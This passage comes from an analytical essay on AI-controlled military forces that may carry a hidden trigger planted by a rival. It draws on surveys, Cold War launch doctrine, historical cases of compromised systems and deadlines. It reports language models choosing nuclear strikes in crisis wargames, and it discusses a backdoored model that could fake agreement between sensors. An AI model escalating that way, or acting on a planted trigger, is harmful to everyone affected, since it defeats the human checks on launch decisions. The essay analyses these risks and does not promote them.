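If the effect is real, a state that distrusts its forces has two motives for automating them. Automation might preserve its ability to retaliate, and it might frighten the rival. But the respondents had no reason to think that the Russian system could fail, whereas a suspected rival would have one if it had planted a trigger inside the system. If that rival agreed with the politicians that the threat had a 39 percent chance of being carried out, but was 70 percent confident that it could disable the launch system first, it would put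 the chance at about 12 percent (39 × 0.3). Much of the deterrent effect would probably disappear.

The surveys also asked how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO respected the threat. In the first public sample, the estimate was more than 13 points higher for the automated system. Standing orders stopped being worthwhile at roughly 5 points in the decision model's example, so a leader in that example who shared the public's fears would have rejected automation. The members of parliament saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. None of these respondents could measure how often such a system would fail.

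A large survey with randomly assigned wording can show how a particular detail changes people's answers, but not what they would do after days of argument, with real forces on alert. Schwartz and Horowitz also studied people facing a threat, not leaders deciding whether to make one. It is a separate question whether a government that suspected its own AI was compromised would let that AI control a launch system. The government would have an obvious reason to refuse, since the rival might be able to turn the system against it.

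### Deadlines in games between language models

Use-or-lose pressure involves limited time to act, and none of these experiments varied how much time people had. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran crisis games with and without deadlines, but the players were language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. On each turn, both models chose from a list of moves ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice.

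GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. In open-ended games, it used nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and won none against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent. Its typical peak of escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to somewhere between threatening the opponent's cities and preparing a final strike. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then on the last turn chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes. A random accident built into the game turned this into an all-out nuclear attack.

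Claude's escalation typically peaked at about the same level, a threat against the opponent's cities, in games with and without a deadline. A deadline therefore did not affect all three models in the same way.

The games also can't isolate the effect of deadlines. Four scenarios had deadlines and three others were open-ended, so the stakes differed as well as the time limits. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the consistency of the models' behaviour points to time pressure. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test.

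In the scenario most like the use-or-lose problem, the instructions strongly favored striking first. Each model read that its opponent might launch within hours, that the side that struck first would probably survive and that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one such game, the only time any model deliberately did so. In another, Claude suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. A model that strikes first after reading those instructions may just be following them, whereas real leaders would have to decide whether to believe the warning.

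A deadline in these games also meant that nothing after the last turn counted. The side with more territory at that point won, and the loser had no later turn in which to retaliate. A model that was losing therefore had little reason for restraint. A real leader may also face a deadline for acting, but the war and its consequences continue after it passes. The results are more relevant to leaders who believe that defeat would end their rule or their country, since they may care little about what happens afterwards.

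A vaguer sense that time was running out had less effect on GPT-5.2. Three of its open-ended games involved a rising power and a declining one, and Payne found that models in every game of this type argued for acting before the balance shifted. GPT-5.2 still lost all three and never went beyond a limited nuclear strike. A fixed end date may matter more than a general fear of decline, but three games are far too few to settle the question.

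Language models also cannot substitute for human cabinets. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and the framing of the scenario easily swayed them. The games are more useful for suggesting what to test on people. They may also be a warning to a leader who consults such a model during a crisis, because advice that seems cautious when there is plenty of time may change when the leader mentions a deadline.

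Leaders who suspect a trigger seldom know when it will be used. The leader in the strait knows that the drones may stop working, but may never reach a turn that is clearly the last. A report that the rival will use the trigger at dawn would make the situation much more like Payne's deadline games. A rival that wanted the drones to launch into a trap would therefore have a reason to plant a false report.

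## Launch on warning and delegated launch since the Cold War

In the wargame, some teams responded to a threat to their command system with standing orders and automatic retaliation. Real governments took similar measures during the Cold War. They feared bombs and cut communication lines rather than poisoned AI models, but they also had to choose between losing the ability to retaliate and risking a launch by mistake.

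### Eisenhower's standing orders

President Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut him off before he could order a response. In the mid-1950s he approved advance instructions for using nuclear weapons in the air defence of the United States. He signed a broader authorization in May 1957, and officials spent the next three years working out the details. According to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, the recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, write that up to seven commanders had such authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

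These officers could fire on their own authority only if there was no time to get a decision from the president. The attack also had to be serious, such as a nuclear strike on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. Their authority ended as soon as anyone could reach the president or a successor. A draft from February 1957, reproduced in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also told commanders to use no more weapons than necessary and to report to the president at once.

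Eisenhower reviewed the wording of the instructions himself. He objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want anyone to assume the authority by accident or on false information. But he accepted a large risk, because the instructions, apart from a reference to missiles, did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun the troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Burr thinks Eisenhower could tolerate this risk because he did not expect Soviet leaders to make decisions that would destroy their own country.

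Delegation also weakens physical safeguards. Feaver and Geers point out that a commander who must be able to act when all communication links are broken needs everything required for a valid order. That commander could make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone further down the chain of command. Officers may also read their authority more broadly than the president does. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay of Strategic Air Command told a presidential commission that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack, although Eisenhower's instructions covered only responses to an attack and not preemption.

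Standing orders can also be far too crude for the crisis that triggers them. By 1968 one US plan provided, under certain circumstances, for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China" if the president had died or disappeared. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Under the old plan, it seems, the United States might have launched nuclear weapons at China after an attack by the Soviet Union alone.

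Eisenhower kept his standing orders secret, whereas the wargame teams planned to announce theirs as a deterrent. He expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them. The orders can have done little to discourage an attack, so their value lay almost entirely in what happened after one. Feaver and Geers note that revealing something about such orders helps deterrence, but revealing too much helps the enemy defeat them. If a state published the firing condition for its AI forces, a planter would also know which signal to fake.

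U.S. presidents were most willing to delegate when the weapons were defensive. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified papers, finds that they were willing to authorize almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. Feaver and Geers think the case for delegation was stronger for defensive weapons, because these were useful for only a few moments and would have exploded mainly over American and Canadian territory, which puts less pressure on the enemy to escalate. A government that distrusts its AI forces might reason the same way about drones that intercept aircraft. But if a trigger can turn those drones against their owner, automatic firing would endanger the owner's aircraft.

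### Launching before the missiles land

Missiles added the fear that a first strike would destroy much of the force in its silos. The remedy was launch on warning. By the early 1960s American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, and the new Minuteman missiles could launch almost at once. The president would still decide whether to launch, but might have to do so based on radar data alone.

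As early as 1960, planners at the National Security Council noted that headquarters could recall a bomber but not a missile, and they thought it essential to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told an air force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive an attack. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts both episodes in its history of the policy.

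Ten years later the argument had shifted. Paul Nitze, a veteran official then negotiating arms limits with the Soviet Union, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, but he acknowledged that the United States could "be forced" into it if the vulnerability of its Minuteman missiles seemed "at least theoretically possible". A state that suspects its own AI forces are compromised is in a similar position, because in Nitze's account a plausible threat was enough, even without proof. Members of a White House committee disagreed in 1971 about when Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten the silos, but some were already asking how leaders would behave in a crisis if they thought a large part of the force was vulnerable.

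Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer who became a leading critic of launch on warning, recalled rehearsing it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, as warning satellites came into service. But *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001) records that a specific option entered the nuclear war plan only in 1979. That autumn William Odom, on President Carter's national security staff, urged the administration to cancel it, arguing that the warning systems were not good enough and that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" in any case.

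Many supporters wanted the ability to launch on warning more than they wanted to use it. A 1975 RAND study recommended developing it so that no enemy could count on catching the missiles in their silos, but advised against declaring it as policy. President Reagan later directed that the United States should not rely on launch on warning irrevocably, but should leave Soviet planners very unsure of what the country would do. The argument has some force, since an attacker that expects to hit empty silos gains little by attacking. But the bluff requires missiles and crews that can launch within minutes, so the danger of a mistaken launch remains even if no president intends to use the option.

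Soviet leaders had at least as much reason to be afraid. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, virtually all the officials said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. The American silos added to that belief because they had little protection and stood close together, which led the Soviet high command to conclude that their missiles were meant for striking first. A state that keeps a vulnerable AI force in the field could give its rival the same impression.

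Analysts disagree about whether this fear led Moscow to adopt launch on warning. The National Security Archive cites Blair's view that it became central to Soviet posture as warning systems improved, and Dvorkin (2015) lists it with first strikes and retaliatory strikes as one of three types of attack that came out of the Cold War. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, argues that the Soviet Union considered it in the late 1960s and rejected it. Soviet radars would have detected an attack too late to allow a decision. American missiles were also too inaccurate in the 1970s to destroy most of the Soviet force. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union prepared to launch while an attack was still under way, but only after detecting the first nuclear explosions on its territory.

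Podvig's account is more detailed and draws on Soviet documents and interviews with a Soviet weapons official. Podvig also accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning, so the disagreement is about what Soviet leaders would have done. If Podvig is right, the Soviet case is good evidence against a simple link between vulnerability and early use. One document suggests that the military expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought those could destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig sees no "use them or lose them" pressure, because the force existed only to retaliate and enough of it would survive. A state whose drones all share one suspect AI model can't count on 15 percent of them surviving, because a single compromise could disable them all.

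### Perimeter and the last human decision

If the Soviet Union waited for explosions before retaliating, an attack could kill its leaders before they ordered a launch. To guard against this, it built Perimeter, a system built around command missiles that could send launch orders directly to the silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. According to *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009), a missile took off from a range east of Stalingrad on 13 November 1984, and about 40 minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites were watching, but the launches attracted little attention.

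Podvig explains that Soviet forces could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the leaders would first issue a "preliminary command", which made a launch possible but did not order one. The command also gave a reserve command post authority to order a launch, but only if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

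Early accounts stressed the automation. Blair (1993) wrote of Russia's "automatic launching" and described American pre-delegation as another version of the doomsday machine, with less gadgetry and more people able to fire. Later accounts describe a person making the decision. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from a book on AI, gives the final decision to a low-ranking bunker officer, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, also describes a single person with a launch button. Podvig reports that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a dangerous period after telling the adversary. The idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated that way. It is still unknown how much freedom the people at the reserve post had.

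The Soviet Union therefore seems to have automated parts of the process while leaving the decision to fire with a human. It accepted the risk that someone far below the leadership would have to judge whether the country had already been destroyed. In return, once its leaders had issued the preliminary command, they did not need to fire on an uncertain warning merely because they might be dead in ten minutes. Although Perimeter was a form of pre-delegation, in this respect it probably made early use less likely.

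Perimeter also depended on several conditions that would be hard to fake together. An enemy might cut the link to the General Staff, but it would also have to convince the reserve post that nuclear weapons had gone off on Soviet soil. If a state let one AI model interpret both the explosion sensors and the communications traffic, a single trigger hidden in the model might fake both conditions. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, and no engineer could show that a model that might contain a hidden trigger meets that standard.

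### Why nobody fired on the false alarms

Both superpowers received false warnings of attack. In the best-known American case, someone loaded a tape for a military exercise into a warning computer. A call reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, in the night. He was about to ring the president, who would have had perhaps three to seven minutes to decide, when he learned that other warning systems showed no attack. Burr dates the call to 1980, but the tape incident is usually dated to 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive records a false warning that day at NORAD, the North American air defence command. A faulty computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980, and officers again found that the sensors themselves showed no attack.

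In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. The duty crew checked its equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the satellite's visual picture showed no launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. The system was also new and not yet reliable. Investigators reportedly found that its software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

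Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, because other command centres would probably have recognized the error too, and the most the leadership could have done at that point was issue the preliminary command. The Soviet posture gave people time to discover a mistake before launching. An American president following a launch-on-warning plan would have had less protection from a similar mistake.

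It also helped that the operators, like Schneider's crew in South Korea, knew their equipment's faults and were slow to trust it. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and the crews at all but one recognized it as an error. In 1978 the commander of a radar site ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, without telling headquarters. The resulting report of a missile attack from China reached the General Staff, and an army command centre then cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

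These cases offer limited reassurance because all of the errors were accidents, and no enemy was trying to make the second sensor agree with the first. Podvig also warns that the Soviet record is incomplete, so historians may have missed some incidents.

### When the warning system is suspect

The earlier example of launch on warning assumed a 5 percent chance of attack on a given night, sensors that detect 95 percent of attacks, and false alarms on 2 percent of quiet nights, which made a warning 71 percent credible. That figure depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At 1 percent, a warning is 83 percent credible. At 5 percent, it is no better than a coin toss:

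P(attack | warning) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50 percent

A leader who trusts the force, and so has a threshold of 75 percent, should fire on a warning only if the false alarm rate is below about 1.7 percent. If the leader thinks there is an even chance that the weapons are compromised, but expects them to work now even if they are, the threshold falls to 67 percent and the limit on the false alarm rate rises to 2.5 percent. If compromised weapons would instead fail now, the threshold rises to 89 percent and the limit drops to about 0.6 percent.

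Doubt about the weapons therefore changes the acceptable error rate by less than one percentage point in the case that favours firing. Doubt about the sensors can easily matter more, because a leader who suspects that the rival can plant false warnings might raise the estimated error rate from 1 to 5 percent. That would rule out launching on a single warning, whatever the state of the weapons.

But the suspicion may also make an attack seem more likely, since a rival that has tampered with the warning system presumably had a reason. If the leader's estimate of the chance of attack before any warning rises from 5 to 20 percent, a warning with a 5 percent false alarm rate is 83 percent likely to be real, the same as before anyone suspected the sensors. Doubt about the sensors is a reason to wait only if it does not also convince the leader that war is close.

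The credibility of a satellite warning depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. In 1969 a White House analyst expected a new warning satellite to produce perhaps one false alarm a year, or about a 0.3 percent chance each night. If the chance of an attack that night were 5 percent, a warning would be about 95 percent likely to be real. On an ordinary night, with a one in 100,000 chance of attack, it would be less than half a percent likely to be real. Petrov's belief that a surprise attack was unlikely was therefore a good reason to doubt the alarm, but a leader several days into a standoff would have less reason to doubt one.

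A second sensor can help a great deal if it works independently. Suppose the first warning leaves the leader 50 percent sure of an attack, and a second sensor has the same detection and false alarm rates as the first. If the second sensor also reports an attack, the estimate rises to 95 percent. If it reports nothing, the estimate falls to 5 percent. Officers resolved the exercise-tape alarm in roughly this way. But if both sensors run the same suspect AI model, a trigger could make them agree, and the second report would add little or nothing.

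An incident in the spring of 2026 showed how AI can weaken this kind of checking even without sabotage. That September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, written for CNN, that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese state-media account of CNN's reporting, adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's cargo list, then used AI to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review found that the chatbot had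 misidentified the cargo.

Officials called off the operation. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). That may overstate the danger, since boarding a ship is far less serious than a nuclear launch. There is also no sign that anyone tampered with the chatbot. But the report could lead readers to think that several kinds of intelligence agreed, when an AI model had supplied the crucial link between them. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), Biddle stresses that this happened under direct human supervision. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have had to check the finished report against the original material, which a president with seven minutes to decide could not do.

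A suspect warning system may also miss a real attack. If a rival halved the detection rate, to 47.5 percent, the chance of an attack on a night without a warning would rise from about 0.3 to 2.7 percent. Even if the sensors detected nothing, that chance would rise only to the original 5 percent. Losing the sensors is therefore a poor reason by itself to strike first, but it makes launch on warning impossible, and a state that had relied on launch on warning might turn to pre-delegation instead.

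Cimbala argues in *Nuclear Deterrence in Cyber-ia* that a government that finds false information in its command system will panic at the thought of losing its military options, and that states relying on launch on warning are especially vulnerable because they have so little time. Broken communications could also stop leaders from learning that a commander with delegated authority believes the conditions for firing have been met. The Cold War false alarms give some reason to expect more restraint, but the people who handled them thought their equipment was unreliable. A government that believes an enemy has corrupted its sensors may find it much harder to wait for confirmation.

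## What states did when they found their systems penetrated

The officers who dismissed the Cold War false alarms had no reason to think an enemy had been inside their equipment, but a few governments and one armed group discovered that an enemy had been inside theirs. Their systems were radios, code keys, centrifuges and pagers rather than AI models, but they faced the same choice between repairing a suspect system and acting before it failed.

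In the 1980s the Warsaw Pact learned from spies about Canopy Wing, an American programme for blocking and faking orders to Soviet forces. In 1985 the United States discovered that John Walker, a former navy communications specialist, had been selling Moscow the keys to American naval codes. In 2010 Iran learned that the Stuxnet worm had been breaking its uranium centrifuges. In September 2024 Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, found out when its pagers blew up that Israel had put explosives in them.

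| Case | What the owner suspected | How certain it was | Crisis under way? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy Wing | Orders to its forces could be blocked or faked | Sure of the plan, not of whether it would work | Severe tension, no open standoff | Apparently repaired the weak links |
| Walker | Moscow could read naval messages | Nearly certain after the arrests | No | Replaced keys and equipment |
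| Stuxnet | First faulty machines, later sabotage | Low for months, then high | Long dispute, no war | Replaced centrifuges and kept enriching |
| Pagers | A few members reportedly had doubts | Low until the explosions | Yes, 11 months of cross-border fire | Kept using them, then threw them away |

### Canopy Wing and the fear of a first strike

*James Hall* (Rijmenants, 2020) reports that Hall, a US Army signals analyst in Berlin, sold the Canopy Wing plans to Soviet and East German intelligence. Gartzke and Lindsay mention only an alleged source inside NATO. The documents they cite include plans to block communications just before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not strike back, and to replace genuine orders to aircraft and submarines with computer-simulated voices. The programme would therefore have disabled some forces and taken control of others. Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact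 officials as recalling that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

The Soviets apparently repaired a weakness that would have let the United States stop their high command from sending orders to its missiles, submarines and aircraft, according to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014). In a later article, Green and Long suggest that the repair for the nuclear forces came in the mid-1980s. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), a news brief published after Hall's conviction, reported that a programme against Soviet communications had cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that Hall had made it useless. The evidence comes from East German sources and from reporting on a spy case, not from Soviet records of the repair.

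Of the three cases in which the owner learned of the threat before an attack, this one came closest to happening in a crisis. In May 1981 the KGB secretly launched Project RYaN, named after the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs of a Western first strike. Hall first approached the Soviets in 1982, so those secrets cannot have prompted the project, but they may have arrived when Soviet fear was at its peak. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) places that peak between 1982 and 1984. In the summer of 1984 the KGB set up a new 300-post division for the project. Its catalogue eventually listed 292 signs of attack, some of them in and around Washington offices and the White House parking lot.

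Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks the real purpose of the search was to let the Soviet Union strike first, although KGB cables referred to retaliation. If so, Moscow was repairing its command links while looking for evidence that would justify early use. The search itself could create alarm, because KGB officers abroad had to report worrying signs even when they did not believe them, and the reports worried headquarters, which asked for more. A government that had its analysts look for signs that a rival was about to activate a hidden trigger could frighten itself in the same way.

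Soviet leaders nevertheless seem to have thought an unprovoked attack unlikely. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the East German security minister that the United States "is preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", and added that he might be wrong. Two years later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that Washington would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. In Ellsberg's model, their estimate of the chance of attack was probably far below their critical risk, so doubts about their command links gave them no reason to strike. The same discovery might have had a different effect on leaders who expected war within days.

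### Stolen keys and tracked submarines

Walker began spying in the late 1960s and recruited a friend, a brother and a son. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after a tip from his former wife. By a Soviet defector's account, Moscow had read more than a million American messages. The director of US naval intelligence, William Studeman, later told a court that the losses could have had "war-winning" implications for the Soviets.

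After the Walker spy ring was exposed, the US Navy issued new keys, hurried older cipher machines out of service and required two people to be present when anyone handled sensitive key material. No public record shows that the United States raised its nuclear alert or loosened its rules for launching. A stolen key can decode only the messages sent with it, so changing the keys protected later messages wherever the machines themselves were still secure. Walker also pleaded guilty and agreed to tell investigators what the ring had sold. The owner of a suspect drone fleet could not restore security in the same way if its engineers had to retrain the model on the same poisoned data, and whoever poisoned the data would be unlikely to confess.

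Reading messages is also less dangerous than controlling weapons. The stolen keys could reveal where ships were going, but they did not stop missiles from launching. American missile submarines transmit very little on patrol, so they probably remained a trusted reserve.

Walker's spy ring probably also led the Soviets to discover that the US Navy could track their missile submarines. By the late 1960s the Navy could follow these submarines for entire patrols, using a network of underwater microphones to guide its own submarines to them. The American submarines followed so closely that they collided with the Soviet ones at least three times in 1970 alone. Green and Long report that a spy ring revealed this ability to the Soviets, and press reports in 1985 connected Walker's ring to a change in Soviet submarine tactics.

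The Soviet Union learned that its rival might be able to sink part of its second-strike force at the start of a war. It built quieter submarines and kept many of them in protected waters near home, from which their longer-range missiles could still reach the United States. According to Green and Long, the US Navy needed years to recover even some of its ability to track them. This case is a more direct test of use-or-lose pressure than the loss of American codes, because the discovery concerned whether nuclear weapons would survive. But Moscow had years to adapt and also had missiles on land.

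The Soviet Union may also have stayed calm partly because it did not know how vulnerable its forces were. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* presents evidence that the United States could also locate some of the mobile land missiles that most analysts considered safe. An admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s recalled being "very comfortable" with its ability to attack Soviet missile submarines at short notice. If Soviet leaders overestimated how much of their force would survive, their restraint is weaker evidence of how a state would behave if it knew that its reserve was compromised too.

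### Stuxnet and machines that seemed to fail by themselves

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel are widely reported to have built, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing operators normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, months before a security company in Belarus found the worm. For much of the attack, Iran was repairing the damage without knowing that it was sabotage. The machines were an old and unreliable design, so Iranian engineers could reasonably have blamed poor parts or their own mistakes.

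Once outside researchers had published the worm's code, Iran could clean its computers and be fairly sure of what had happened. It replaced the broken machines, and by 2013 it had installed roughly twice as many centrifuges as before the attack. It also built up its own hacking forces. American officials later blamed Iran for attacks on US banks and for a 2012 attack that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the state oil company Saudi Aramco. Those attacks came well after the discovery and served as retaliation, not as a way to use a weapon before Iran lost it.

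Lindsay explains why such a discovery might even reduce the fear of an immediate attack. A state that finds covert sabotage learns that its rival is hostile, but also that it chose sabotage over an air strike. Lindsay thinks the victim will improve its defences and enter the next crisis with more confidence and less trust. He considers this very plausible but only an indirect route to nuclear war.

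Centrifuges are also a poor comparison for missiles or drones because they are not weapons, so Iran had no equivalent of early use. Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, adds that Stuxnet killed nobody and did limited damage despite years of expert work. If a trigger grounded a state's air defence force during a blockade, that state would have much less time to investigate than Iran had.

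### The pagers: a planter that hurried

Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, used front companies to sell Hezbollah thousands of pagers with explosives hidden in their batteries. Israel detonated them on 17 September 2024, before Hezbollah had worked out what was wrong with them, and set off booby-trapped walkie-talkies the next day. The two attacks killed at least 37 people and wounded about 3,000.

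Axios reported that week, citing US officials, that Israel had acted because it feared Hezbollah might discover the operation. One of the officials called it a "use it or lose it moment". A former Israeli official said the plan had been to save the pagers for the opening blow of an all-out war. The Middle East news site Al-Monitor reported that two Hezbollah members had become suspicious of the devices. If these accounts are right, Israel behaved as Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts.

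However, the reports came from anonymous officials, and Israel had other reasons to escalate. Just before the attack, its security cabinet had made the return of displaced residents to northern Israel an official war aim. Israel began a massive bombing campaign on 23 September and killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, four days later. Fear of discovery is a good explanation for why Israel attacked when it did, but a much weaker one for why it widened the war. The Mossad could also be patient. According to The Washington Post, it began placing the walkie-talkies in Lebanon in 2015 and for nine years used them only to listen.

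Hezbollah had been checking its equipment for threats, but Reuters reported that it was still handing out new pagers hours before they exploded. The checks had evidently given Hezbollah enough confidence to keep using the pagers, and thousands of them exploded at once. A drone fleet that passes an audit presents a similar risk. The discovery that the pagers were compromised also came too late to save people carrying walkie-talkies, which exploded the next day.

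Hezbollah continued to fire rockets, but it did not immediately launch the enormous barrage that many analysts had expected in a full war. This could have been restraint, but it could equally have been the result of wounded commanders, broken communications and Israeli strikes on its launchers. The case is therefore poor evidence about what a system's owner does when it discovers a compromise in time, though it is good evidence that the side that planted the compromise may hurry to use it.

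### Repair was possible

When owners had time to respond, they repaired or replaced the system, or changed how they used it. There is no sign that any of these governments struck first because of what it had found. Hezbollah abandoned its pagers, but only after Israel had detonated them. These cases suggest that owners do not automatically panic when they find an enemy inside a system, even a very important one.

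These states could wait, though. The Soviet Union had years to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy could change its keys without disarming itself. Both superpowers also had other nuclear forces. The leader in the strait may have only a few hours, need weeks to make a repair and have no trusted reserve. That leader can learn little from Moscow's repair of its command links unless a repair can be completed before the rival can attack.

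Discovering a penetration during a crisis could also change how the victim reads the rival's intentions. Lindsay describes a state that finds and stops an attempt to disable its nuclear command, and decides the attempt was the start of a first strike. It might launch even though its command system now works perfectly. He notes that this requires a further assumption, since the state can trust its forces again. For AI forces, the assumption is easier to accept if engineers have found one trigger and the leader suspects there are more.

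The discovery could instead persuade the victim to back down, but Lindsay warns that a state that does so may enter the next crisis with better defences and more willingness to take risks. None of the four cases clearly shows a state backing down, so this possibility, like the more frightening one, remains mostly theoretical.

### How rarely fear starts a war

Evidence about preemption in general points toward restraint. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 interstate wars since 1816 and classified three, or about 4 percent, as preemptive: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon.

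An essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, argues that states rarely strike first because they can rarely tell whether a rival's preparations are aggressive or defensive. A state that strikes first may also lose allies. Hours before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, expected an attack that day but rejected a preemptive air strike, partly because she feared losing American support.

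Reiter's count depends on deciding which motive came first. Historians still argue about whether Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared an immediate attack or because it feared Russia's growing strength, which would make the war preventive. A broader count classifies 19 to 33 percent of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars as preemptive or preventive, depending on the coding rules. If a hidden trigger caused a state to start a preventive war while its drones still worked, Reiter's rule would exclude that war.

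A bigger problem is that Reiter's figure gives the share of wars that began as preemption, whereas a leader needs to know how often states that fear an imminent attack strike first. Three preemptive wars since 1816 would mean a rate of 3 percent if there had been 100 such scares, but 25 percent if there had been only 12. Nobody has a reliable list of those scares. The standard list of interstate wars also leaves out clashes with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths, so a drone strike that sank a few ships and then stopped would not count.

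None of Reiter's three wars began because a government thought an enemy had tampered with its weapons. But few governments can have believed this during a crisis, so the absence of such wars is only weak evidence that suspicion is safe. The base rate is most useful for checking theories that fear quickly leads to war. It is a reason to start with a low estimate of the chance of early use, then raise it if the state expects an attack and cannot repair its forces.

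### The discoveries that stayed secret

The known cases became public because something went wrong for the people keeping them secret. An East German interpreter defected and exposed Hall, Walker's former wife called the FBI, Stuxnet spread beyond its target, and the pagers exploded. A government that finds an intrusion and quietly repairs it has good reason to say nothing, since an announcement would show the intruder what the government had found. There may be many such repairs, in which case the public record understates how often states respond calmly.

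Near-misses would be absent from the record for the same reason. A leader might have put forces on alert, given local commanders permission to fire and then cancelled both orders once engineers had fixed the fault. Unless the other side noticed, historians might never hear of it. If the news of Canopy Wing briefly made Soviet commanders more willing to launch, the evidence may have been destroyed or may still be secret. East German foreign intelligence destroyed most of its files before German unification, and Fischer thinks Russia is unlikely to release new records on the Soviet alert.

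A large war would be much harder to hide, so the absence of any known war that began this way is some evidence against a push toward early use, but only weak evidence with so few cases. If each of the four discoveries made in time to respond (Canopy Wing, the tracked submarines, Walker and Stuxnet) had carried a 30 percent chance of leading the owner to attack, there would still have been about a 24 percent chance that none of them did (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Three of the four also took place outside an acute crisis, when most owners would likely wait even if suspected compromise does push states toward early use.

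## What current doctrine says about endangered command

Governments that found an enemy inside their systems mostly kept quiet about it, but several nuclear states have published what they might do if someone attacked their command. North Korea has gone furthest, with a September 2022 law under which "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. A later constitution lets the country's leader delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons. Many press reports treat these two different provisions as one.

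### North Korea's law of 2022

In *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, Davenport (2022) notes that the law leaves every decision on nuclear use to Kim Jong Un alone. The automatic strike it provides for would follow an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport thinks the automatic-strike clause is meant to deter a decapitation strike, an attack that kills the leadership so that nobody can order retaliation. The United States and South Korea have rehearsed such an attack in joint exercises.

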